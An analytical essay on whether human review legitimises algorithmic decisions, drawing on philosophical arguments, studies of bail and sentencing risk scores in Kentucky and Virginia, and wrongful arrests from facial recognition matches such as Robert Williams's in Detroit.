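Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the individuals affected. Under his publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether someone is exercising power properly and has the right to do so. He imagines a town that picks 1,000 residents at random to serve as litter constables, notifies them directly and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some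 litter. The stranger may be a constable but has no way to show it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

To meet this requirement with a predictive model, an institution would have to disclose the rules it applies and the data it relies on. Outsiders should be able to find out whether a decision would change if only the person's race were different, or if the data changed slightly. They also need an audit trail that connects each decision to somebody with the authority to make it. Lazar's example of a failure is Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that sent thousands of debt notices to people it identified as having been overpaid benefits. A class action revealed that the software averaged people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied.

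None of this obviously requires a person to review each case. An agency could publish its rules and error rates, keep full records and explain individual decisions on request. Lazar allows that an explanation of the system as a whole may be enough. Human review could even make decisions harder to explain, since software can log every step but an official may never record their reasons.

The best reply is that the public will not notice everything. VioGén had been running for 14 years when Eticas began its outside audit, and few outsiders will ever check one patient's scan. Lazar suggests that a person often has no valid complaint about a justified decision, even if the procedure was improper. But Paul cannot tell whether his result was justified until somebody explains it to him.

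Review provides this kind of answerability only if Paul learns of the decision and its reasons and can challenge them before someone other than the original reviewer. If the reasons are inadequate, that person must be able to order a new decision or impose some penalty. The file should show what the first reviewer considered and who authorised the model.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, sets accuracy aside by supposing that an AI system consistently reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She argues that handing life-altering decisions to it would still be wrong:

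1. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall describes as the respect due to people simply as moral agents.
2. When a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires a person to endorse the decision for that individual, with an awareness of what it will mean for them.
3. An AI system cannot do so, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
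4. Handing over the decision therefore degrades the individual's dignity, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka is thinking mainly of people such as judges and doctors, who already have duties to the individuals they judge or treat. She believes that the decision-makers lose something too. A judge who has to punish a particular defendant has reason to ask whether the punishment is just, but may stop asking if the job is only to report an algorithm's output.

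Crootof and colleagues quote the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who calls the idea that automated decisions offend dignity "neo-Luddite". They also distinguish two versions of the dignity argument. In the strong version, a human presence by itself makes a decision more humane, which is hard to believe when the official pays no attention to the person affected. In the weaker version, the official has to do something useful, such as considering the context or hearing a challenge.

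Mistakes can also harm people's dignity. Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients, a device would wrongly send home 20 and a specialist working alone would wrongly send home 50. Insisting that the specialist decide alone would leave 30 more people without the care they need, which does not seem to respect them.

But a clinic can use both. A doctor can consult the device, decide, and tell Paul the result herself. Susienka objects to people reporting a machine's conclusion without making it their own, but her objection is compatible with using that conclusion as evidence. However, she doubts that the power to override the machine is enough, because reviewers face pressure to conform and frequent overrides would reduce the efficiency that made the system attractive.

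Susienka's standard is demanding, but a doctor could meet it. Doctors take responsibility for decisions that rely on laboratory tests they could not perform themselves. They can do the same with IDx-DR if they have good grounds for trusting it and have thought about Paul's circumstances. Susienka goes too far when she says that we learn nothing about an individual case from probability, since a 60% risk of disease would be an excellent reason to refer Paul. She needs only the weaker claim that the percentage does not capture what losing his sight would mean to him.

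A procedure that respects dignity in this sense needs an identifiable person who understands what is at stake for the individual, makes a decision they are willing to take responsibility for, and communicates it. An anonymous official who approves a list of names would not qualify, even if everyone on the list got the right result. Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. When Huq examined the idea in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), no jurisdiction had defined such a right precisely.

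### Taking the blame

Susienka's concern applies even when a decision is correct. A separate argument for human involvement is that somebody should accept the blame for a wrongful decision and put it right. A model cannot do either, so a person should be in charge of the decision.

An institution can easily satisfy this argument by appointing someone to blame. The researcher M.C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology. Crootof and colleagues add that this also shields the people who designed, bought and deployed it.

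Crootof and colleagues illustrate the problem with the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and allowed sailors to transfer the steering from one station to another without realising it. The screen showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. According to Crootof and colleagues, nobody who developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences, and the Navy committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version for its destroyers.

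Blame should arguably depend on control. Crootof and colleagues say that a human reviewer might legitimately bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An overloaded Spanish police officer has the power to override VioGén but not the time, and blaming that officer alone for a missed danger would excuse whoever set the caseload. In the case that matches Escarraman's, the National Court held the state liable, which shows that an institution can be held liable for a failure without attributing it to one employee.

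If a reviewer lacks any of those four things, the argument from responsibility supports blaming the managers and developers, and no longer supports having the reviewer. An institution that wants to assign blame fairly therefore needs a record of who chose the model, its target and its threshold. It also needs to protect reviewers whose reasonable overrides turn out badly, because otherwise their safest course is to accept the model's output.

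### One reviewer, several roles

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person may play in an algorithmic decision. The person may correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, slow it down, help people to use it, or be there simply to keep a job. The remaining four matter most to the arguments about what institutions owe people:

- In a justificatory role, the person gives reasons for the decision.
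- In a dignitary role, the person protects the dignity of the individual affected.
- In an accountability role, the person carries the liability or the blame.
- In a stand-in role, the person's presence serves as proof that the institution has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not it has achieved anything.

A reviewer can succeed in some of these roles and fail in others. The table describes four hypothetical employees at an agency that uses software to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. All four have the formal power to withdraw an accusation.

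| What the employee does | Justificatory | Dignitary | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the evidence and writes a full explanation, but never hears from the claimant | Yes | Weakly | Yes |
| Meets the claimant and listens, but cannot find out why the software made the accusation | No | Partly | No, for lack of information |
| Investigates thoroughly, but sends the claimant only the result | No | Weakly | Yes, but only to managers |
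| Signs 400 accusations a day | No | No | Only as a scapegoat |

Any of the four could fill the stand-in role, because the agency could say in each case that a person had reviewed the accusation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people who now work alongside algorithms fill this role.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often did not check. If they did not reply, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

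The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but the gap suggests that reviewers prevented many errors. Even after review, an accusation was not much more likely to be right than wrong. The error rates also don't show whether any reviewer could have told a claimant what the evidence was or would have been held responsible for a mistake, and a promise to involve a person in every case doesn't settle either question.

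The roles can also conflict. A reviewer who adjusts decisions to individual circumstances may make them less consistent, and an institution may keep a less accurate human decision-maker for the sake of dignity. Professional groups sometimes say that their members are needed to catch errors when they mainly want to protect jobs, and Crootof and colleagues point out that better software might catch them instead. They recommend that lawmakers state what a reviewer is for, or require the institution to state it. Lawmakers could apply lighter oversight to an institution that defends its stated purpose well, and courts could presume bad faith when an institution refuses to state one.

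How much each role matters depends on the decision. When the decision is whether to shoot down an incoming missile, the target is not a person who could be owed a human decision. Criminal sentencing is near the other extreme. Crootof and colleagues doubt that an algorithm could predict reoffending better than a judge, but argue that even if one could, the reasons and respect a judge can offer might justify keeping judges at the centre of the process.

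## Judges who see risk scores in bail and sentencing

American judges see risk scores mainly at two points. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home before trial and whether they must first put up money (money bail). After a conviction, a judge chooses the sentence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that by 2019, courts in at least 35 states used risk tools at sentencing in some or all of their counties.

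A bail decision can keep a defendant in jail for as long as a short sentence would. In August 2018, a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, whom police had arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*).

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Most of these tools are checklists. Developers search old court records for facts that tended to go with later arrests or missed court dates, and give each fact a number of points. The table shows the checklist Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013, which McKay reproduces, and applies it to an invented defendant.

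| Fact about the defendant | Points | Invented defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No verified local address for the past year | 2 | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 | 0 |
| Current charge is a serious felony | 1 | 0 |
| Another case was already pending | 7 | 7 |
| Missed court on a felony or misdemeanour charge | 2 | 0 |
| Missed court on a criminal traffic charge | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 | 2 |
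| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 13 |

Kentucky classed 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The invented defendant has 13 points. If he lost his job and could not show another means of support, he would have 14 and count as high risk. The judge would hear only the level, so would not know that one point for unemployment had moved him from moderate to high.

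The tools predict better than chance, but not by a wide margin. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, cites an analysis of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the ranking measure described earlier for Epic's sepsis model. Such a tool gives a defendant who later misses court or is rearrested a higher score than one who does neither about two times in three.

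Judges record departures from a recommendation in very different ways. In Kentucky, a court officer interviewed the defendant, then telephoned a judge, who decided within a few minutes. From June 2011 the judge had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation of lenient bail, but Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, notes that the judge could simply say a couple of words, such as "flight risk".

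Virginia judges can reject a recommendation based on a risk score without explaining why, although they must explain in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines. For each felony, the judge receives worksheets with a recommended range of sentences. If a nonviolent offender scores low enough, a ticked box on the cover page recommends an alternative punishment, usually probation in place of jail or a shorter jail term in place of prison. The exact score is on a later page, with no estimate of how likely the person is to reoffend. The ticked box adds the alternative to the sentences that comply with the guidelines, but the usual jail term still complies, so a judge who imposes it doesn't have to give a reason.

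### Loomis and the written warnings

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to justify the use of a risk score in sentencing by relying on judicial discretion. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing included scores from the commercial tool COMPAS, which rated him as high risk. The trial judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

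Loomis argued that he could not check a score whose formula was a trade secret, that the score described a group rather than him, and that the tool improperly took account of his sex. The court rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must state other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must also warn the judge in writing, among other things, that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may overrate the risk of minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but *Assessing Risk* expects defendants to raise the same constitutional concern again.

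The court's solution is awkward because the score adds nothing to a sentence that other factors fully support. If those factors do not fully support the sentence, the score has done what the court prohibited, and nobody could tell from the judge's reasons. The warnings are also hard to act on, because a judge who reads that COMPAS may overestimate the risk posed by minority offenders does not learn by how much, or whether it has done so for the defendant being sentenced.

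Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They gave 878 Americans with jury experience a set of 50 real cases in which the researchers knew who had reoffended. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence in those estimates, but didn't change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying who would reoffend. Using plainer wording or telling participants how inaccurate the tool was made no real difference. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača added striking graphics, feedback and payment for correct answers, participants followed the advice less, but the drop was mostly in cases where the advice was closer to the truth.

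The experiment does not support the idea that a general warning enables a person to correct a particular score. But it studied jurors, and a judge who reads the same warning every week might learn to use it or stop noticing it.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky's judges could already hear defendants' risk levels before June 2011, when a new law began recommending no money bail for those at low or moderate risk, who made up about 90% of cases. Albright used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the risk prediction. She compared how bail decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants with how they changed for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

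The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. Part of that rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to hear them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the advice alone made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants near the cutoff.

Judges became more lenient even where the tool gave them no new information. For people facing a misdemeanour charge with no risk factors, the share of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Voters elect Kentucky's judges and may blame them for releasing somebody who commits a crime, but voters never find out which detained defendants would have behaved well. After 2011, judges could attribute a release to the legislature's policy. The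 data are consistent with this explanation but don't show what judges were thinking. If Albright is right, the law made judges' review less harsh by making them less accountable for leniency.

Many judges rejected the advice all the same. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, releases of low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed it. They rose by four, from 63% to 67%. (Releases rose less than lenient bail decisions partly because some defendants had been able to pay their bail anyway.)

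The effect also differed by race. In Albright's 2024 draft, white and Black defendants at low or moderate risk had similar chances of avoiding money bail before the law, but afterwards white defendants were 10 percentage points more likely to avoid it. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Across all risk levels the gap was 9.3 points, but it would have been 3.3 if every judge had followed the recommendation. So judges overrode the recommendation to set harsher conditions more often when the defendant was Black.

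Most of the gap came from differences between judges rather than from individual judges treating Black defendants worse. When Albright compared only defendants who came before the same judge, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Suppose, for example, that one judge sees 90 white defendants and 10 Black defendants and becomes 20 points more lenient with everybody, while another sees 50 of each and becomes five points more lenient with everybody. Leniency would rise by an average of 14.6 points for white defendants and 7.5 for Black defendants, even though neither judge treated the two groups differently.

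Kentucky's judges followed this pattern. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation about four points less. Albright suggests that judges expected less political protection in racially mixed counties, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether a county is rural. The 2025 version of the paper leaves the racial analysis out of its main text, so this finding deserves more caution than the overall effect.

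### Virginia's sentencing scores

Economists had expected risk tools to achieve a lot. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a well-known simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in which an algorithm making bail decisions cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. The real judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, and seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. Because the algorithm made the decisions in the simulation, Virginia's experience is a better guide to what happens when a judge can disagree with it.

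Virginia introduced its risk assessment tool for nonviolent offenders statewide in July 2002. The legislature wanted to keep a quarter of these offenders out of jail and prison, so officials set the cutoff so that the tool would recommend alternatives for the 25% with the lowest risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just above and below the cutoff. Those who barely qualified for the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The tool therefore influenced judges, though fewer than half of the people it recommended for an alternative received one.

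Stevenson and Doleac also compared sentences before and after the change with sentences for offences the tool did not cover. Judges had become more lenient with low scorers and harsher with high scorers. These effects cancelled out, so imprisonment did not fall, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending did. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reaches the same conclusion. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, and only half of those surveyed said they always or almost always considered them.

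Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them higher scores. Yet judges were six or seven percentage points more likely to grant an alternative to defendants under 23 than to older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence. After the tool arrived, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by four points relative to older defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

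The racial results are mixed. Across the state, the tool had no detectable effect on the gap between Black and white defendants. Among defendants whose scores were too high for the tool to recommend an alternative, judges were about three percentage points less likely to grant one to a Black defendant than to a similar white defendant. In the courts that relied on the tool most, Black defendants' sentences grew about 17% longer relative to white defendants'. Removing judges' discretion might not have helped. In one simulation, full compliance with the tool raised Black defendants' relative chance of imprisonment by 3.7 percentage points, although that result weakened when the researchers defined compliance differently.

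A separate Virginia tool for sex offenders allowed judges to impose longer sentences than the guidelines normally permit when scores were high. Low scores had no formal effect, yet average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient, much as the recommendation seems to have done in Kentucky.

### Experiments in court and online

In a before-and-after comparison, some other change can look like the effect of a tool. A randomised trial avoids this problem. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed the first one in a working court in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that scores nine facts about a defendant. The court gave the assessment to the judge in randomly chosen cases and withheld it in the others.

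The trial covered 1,891 cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but made false positive and false negative errors about as often as judges who did not see it. The 70% figure alone is weak evidence about deference, as is the 95% agreement rate under VioGén. The trial could have missed a small effect, but a large improvement seems unlikely. If the cases split evenly and about 30% of defendants reoffended, the margin of error on a simple comparison would be about four percentage points.

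A later analysis of the trial found that the tool's recommendations alone were worse than the judges' own decisions, because they would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often. Overriding the tool was therefore probably a good idea on average in this court. That may not hold elsewhere, since in a study Narayanan cites, few judges beat an algorithm by overriding it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the successful judges in that sample of 62 were less likely to release defendants whose files recorded violence or other aggravating circumstances. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

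In an online experiment published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether real past defendants would reoffend or miss court. Participants who saw an algorithm's estimate predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The algorithm's advice also raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

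Green and Chen's second experiment, in 2021, is more troubling for the defence of judicial discretion. They asked 2,140 people to make decisions as well as predictions, either about releasing defendants or about granting government home-improvement loans. Seeing a score changed how much weight people gave to risk. This shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% in the bail cases and reduced lending by 8.3% in the loan cases. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that a tool can improve predictions while undermining a policy's other goals. A risk score may lead judges to give less thought to mercy or rehabilitation, even when they are free to consider them.

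These participants had no legal training, and nobody's liberty depended on their answers. Virginia's judges, by contrast, kept treating youth as a reason for leniency after they began to see scores. But in an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, summarised in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms*, risk information made judges' sentences more severe for poorer defendants but not for affluent ones.

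Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. Most of the good studies concern a few American tools, and few follow the same judges over many years. Even so, rubber-stamping does not appear to be the main danger in these courts, perhaps partly because judges are independent. Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that Virginia's judges overrode 57% of recommendations for an alternative punishment and 27% of recommendations against one. The immigration officers Hausman studied almost never overrode a recommendation to detain.

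### When discretion adds unequal treatment

Judges meet many of the conditions for a reviewer set out in earlier arguments. The law authorises them to decide, they can and do reject scores, they often have to give reasons, and defendants can appeal. But their review is less impressive in practice. In Kentucky, two officials first discussed a defendant's case by phone instead of holding a hearing. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the two sides have often agreed on a sentence before the judge sees the case. Garrett and Monahan explain in *Judging Risk* that federal courts held that the cash-bail system in Harris County, Texas, violated due process because judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

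A Black defendant in Kentucky who has to post money bail despite a low score can complain that a white defendant with the same score would probably have been released without posting any. The judge might truthfully reply that she treats everyone in her courtroom alike. That answers an accusation of personal bias, but not his complaint against the state, which adopted one recommendation for everybody and then let its benefits depend on the county. An appeal would not help him much either, because a higher court reading only his file would find nothing unusual in it.

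The best defence of discretion is that a judge may rightly weigh aims that the score omits. Youth is the clearest example. It raises a defendant's risk score because young people reoffend more, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because people whose brains are still developing are more impulsive and less to blame. A judge who simply followed the score would punish a 20-year-old more severely for his youth, even though it makes him less culpable. Someone who calls every departure from the score a prediction error assumes that preventing crime is the only purpose of sentencing.

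This defence is weaker for bail, where the judge's legal task is to make sure that the defendant returns to court and does not endanger the public. Blame should not matter to that decision, although the damage that jail does to a teenager still might.

The defence also covers a departure only when the judge can state the reason openly and apply it to everyone in the same position. Leniency because a defendant is 19 passes that test, provided that Black 19-year-olds benefit from it as much as white ones. No judge could openly defend the three-point racial gap among Virginia's higher scorers. Some of that gap may reflect legitimate facts that the researchers could not see, but the state should not expect defendants to accept that without evidence.

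Unequal discretion therefore weakens human review as a justification, but it does not show that following the score would be better. Following the recommendations would have narrowed the racial gap in Kentucky, but in Virginia it might have widened the gap and would have sent many more young people to jail. Lee and colleagues note that human judgement has reduced disparities in child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A court system has to find out whether its judges' discretion is helping or hurting, which requires knowing why they depart from the tool.

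Virginia could start by requiring judges to give written reasons when they refuse offenders with low risk scores an alternative to jail. Most of the Virginia judges surveyed by Monahan, Metz and Garrett opposed such a rule. Without it, a defendant can go to jail against the recommendation of the state's risk tool and never learn whether the judge had a good reason.

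## Police checks on facial recognition matches

A judge who departs from a risk score may have a good reason that the score leaves out, such as the defendant's youth. An officer who checks a facial recognition match has the narrower job of finding out whether two photographs show the same person, so the main test of this review is whether it catches wrong matches.

American police often have several people check a match before an arrest. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit. A state examiner, three detectives, a security contractor, a sergeant, a prosecutor and a magistrate all had some part in the case before the arrest. It was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on a false match, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

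### From a video still to an arrest

Much of what is known about the investigation comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of Michigan filed for Williams. The city later settled without admitting liability, so parts of this account are allegations that no court has tested.

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The store's cameras filmed him from above and at a distance, and a baseball cap shaded his face. Five months later a detective chose a blurry still as the probe image, the picture that facial recognition software compares with its database. Detroit's analysts forwarded it to the Michigan State Police, whose software compared it with 49 million photographs, according to Criminal Legal News.

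The examiner who ran the search explained the next steps under oath in the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). Two algorithms search a state database of driving licence photos and mugshots, and each returns either 243 candidates or none. A third searches an FBI database and returns either 50 or none. A full list therefore doesn't mean the culprit is on it. King (2024) likewise writes in *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King*, prepared for Williams's side, that a search returns similar faces and that nobody should expect a positive identification from it.

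Coulson then compares the candidates with the probe one at a time, looking at features such as the eyelids, nostrils and ears. If the probe is very clear, the person in it is usually among the first 25 candidates, but if it is poor, she typically looks at up to 150. She writes up only the comparisons that produce a lead, so the file doesn't show whom she rejected or how closely they matched.

Her search produced an expired licence photo of Williams. The state also had a newer photo of him, which had not come up as a likely match. The report she sent to Detroit left out the software's confidence score and the other candidates. It carried a notice in capitals that the result was only an investigative lead and not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

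Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. According to the complaint, Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit during the theft, but Bussa never checked where he had been. Bussa believed the thief had probably robbed other shops, and police had a number plate from those thefts that had no connection to Williams.

Bussa put Williams's current licence photo in an array with five others. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court, so Bussa showed the array to a security contractor who had only watched the video. The contractor knew that facial recognition had produced a suspect, and she held a still from the video beside the photos while Bussa stood nearby. After seven minutes, she picked Williams.

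Bussa wrote his warrant request the same day. He called the match a "hit" and reported the contractor's choice without mentioning that she had not seen the theft. No supervisor from his chain of command was in the office, so a sergeant who worked in timekeeping signed the request. A prosecutor and a magistrate then approved it, but neither could compare the faces because Bussa did not send them the video. Officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

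### Why the witness added so little

The contractor's choice mostly repeated the software's match, though it looked like a second piece of evidence. Kovera, a psychologist who gave expert evidence for Williams, points out in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (2023) that software had selected Williams's photo from millions for its resemblance to the thief, while a detective had taken the other five from a stock of saved photos. Witnesses tend to pick the face that best matches the one they have in mind, if the match seems good enough, so an innocent man whom software chose as a lookalike will tend to stand out. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls this a rigged lineup.

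To see how much this matters, suppose police put 100 suspects into separate lineups and 20 of them are guilty, so the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 4. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time, which was the rate in an experiment Kovera cites where people had just seen the target for 30 seconds. The other numbers in the table are invented.

| | Innocent suspects are software-selected lookalikes | Innocent suspects are randomly chosen stand-ins |
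|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects picked, out of 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Chance that a witness picks an innocent suspect | 50% | 10% |
| Innocent suspects picked, out of 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Probability that a picked suspect is guilty | 14 of 54, or 26% | 14 of 22, or 64% |

The odds of guilt after a person fails a check equal the odds before it, multiplied by the chance that a guilty person fails and divided by the chance that an innocent person does. For the lookalikes, the new odds are 1/4 × 70/50, or 0.35, which is a probability of 26%. The witness's identification raises the probability of guilt by only six percentage points, although a detective who hears "that's him" may feel close to certain.

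Adding more reviewers doesn't help if they look at the same evidence. If a supervisor compares the same faces and agrees with the witness in all 54 cases, the probability that a suspect is guilty stays at 26%. Phone location records are more useful because they don't depend on whether a suspect looks like the thief. Suppose an officer uses them to clear 36 of the 40 innocent suspects and wrongly clears one of the 14 guilty ones. Then 13 of the remaining 17 suspects are guilty, or 76%.

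The real starting odds may be lower than 1 to 4. James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, estimated that the technology would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police used it by itself. His figure was rough, but if only 4% of leads were right, a witness who picked the lookalike would raise the probability of guilt to less than 6%.

Better lineups help to a limited extent. In one experiment Kovera describes, researchers staged an act of vandalism and later showed witnesses a lineup without the vandal. When the instructions suggested that he was there, 78% of witnesses picked somebody, compared with 33% when they were told he might not be. In another experiment, identifications of the suspect were twice as informative when the person running the lineup did not know who the suspect was. Doubling the evidential value of the witness's choice in the lookalike example would raise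 the probability of guilt from 26% to 41%, so the suspect would still more likely be innocent than guilty.

### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit paid Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The city also accepted new police rules, attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). The court can enforce them until June 2028.

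The most important rule bars police from arresting someone or asking for a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a lineup identification. They also need independent, reliable evidence, such as phone data or DNA. A second rule requires police to have an independent basis for suspecting someone before they put that person in a photo lineup. In the calculation, this second rule raises the odds that the person is the culprit before the witness sees the lineup.

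Other rules make the lineup less suggestive. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may take part, which would have excluded the security contractor. An investigator who doesn't know who the suspect is must show the photos one at a time, may not mention facial recognition, and must record how confident the witness is. Police also may not use the photo that the software matched, but this rule would have made little difference to Williams, because Bussa had already replaced the matched photo with a newer one, and using a different photo of a lookalike doesn't remove the resemblance.

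The new lead report must state how many other photos of the person are in the database and when they were taken. In Williams's case, this would have shown that the software had not selected his newer photo. Detroit must give these reports to the prosecutor if anyone is charged, so defence lawyers may get to see them.

The rules also require two examiners and a supervisor to approve each lead, and two commanding officers to approve an arrest or warrant request in writing. The examiners and supervisor mainly compare faces, so their agreement is weak evidence that the match is correct. The commanding officers can assess more than the resemblance, because the form they review lists the further investigation that supports the arrest.

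Detroit's history is a reason to doubt that sign-offs are enough. Police told Michigan Public that after Williams's arrest they had created a policy with three independent sign-offs (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). Yet in 2023 officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match, and held her for 11 hours. The department ran 100 facial recognition searches that year, down from 136 in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. All three people whom Detroit police are known to have wrongly arrested after a match are Black. In US government tests, most algorithms misidentified people with darker skin more often, although the differences were very small for the most accurate ones.

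### Known wrongful arrests by late 2026

By September 2026 there were at least 16 known cases of police wrongfully arresting someone because of a facial recognition match, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. In June the count was at least 15, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*.

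The true number is probably higher than 16. Most people learn of a match only if police disclose it, and an ACLU lawyer says that officers sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of AI. A lawsuit alleges that police in Reno, Nevada, have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on matches (Biometric Update, *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*). If even a small part of that allegation is true, the true number is far higher.

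The table lists four recent cases. Most of the details come from the plaintiffs' lawsuits. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes one of the cases, Alain Vizcay Osorio's.

| Person and place of investigation | Accusation | What police had or could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Killinger, Reno, Nevada | Trespassing at a casino | Several identity documents in his own name, which he was carrying |
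| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Florence, Kentucky | Cheque fraud | Whether he was at the bank when someone presented the cheque |
| Robert Dillon, Jacksonville Beach, Florida | Trying to lure a child | His home more than 300 miles away, although the suspect was supposedly a regular customer |
| Angela Lipps, Fargo, North Dakota | Bank theft | Travel and financial records, and a neck tattoo that the suspect lacked |

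These checks required no skill in comparing faces. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, Lipps lived about 1,200 miles from Fargo, and no records connected her to the thefts. She spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in December 2025, and by then she had lost her home and car. The city has acknowledged errors in the investigation.

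Police in neighbouring West Fargo reviewed the same match in her case and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Both departments had a person check the match, but only West Fargo's treated the lack of other evidence as a reason not to proceed.

Killinger's arrest shows how automation bias can lead an officer to treat contrary evidence as grounds for more suspicion. Killinger had a valid driving licence in a different name from the match, and the officer suspected that he had accomplices at the motor vehicles department. The officer phoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest and check the man's fingerprints. At a deposition in 2026 the officer, a rookie at the time of the arrest, took full responsibility. He seems to have accepted more blame than he deserved, since his department had no policy on the technology and his supervisor had approved the arrest.

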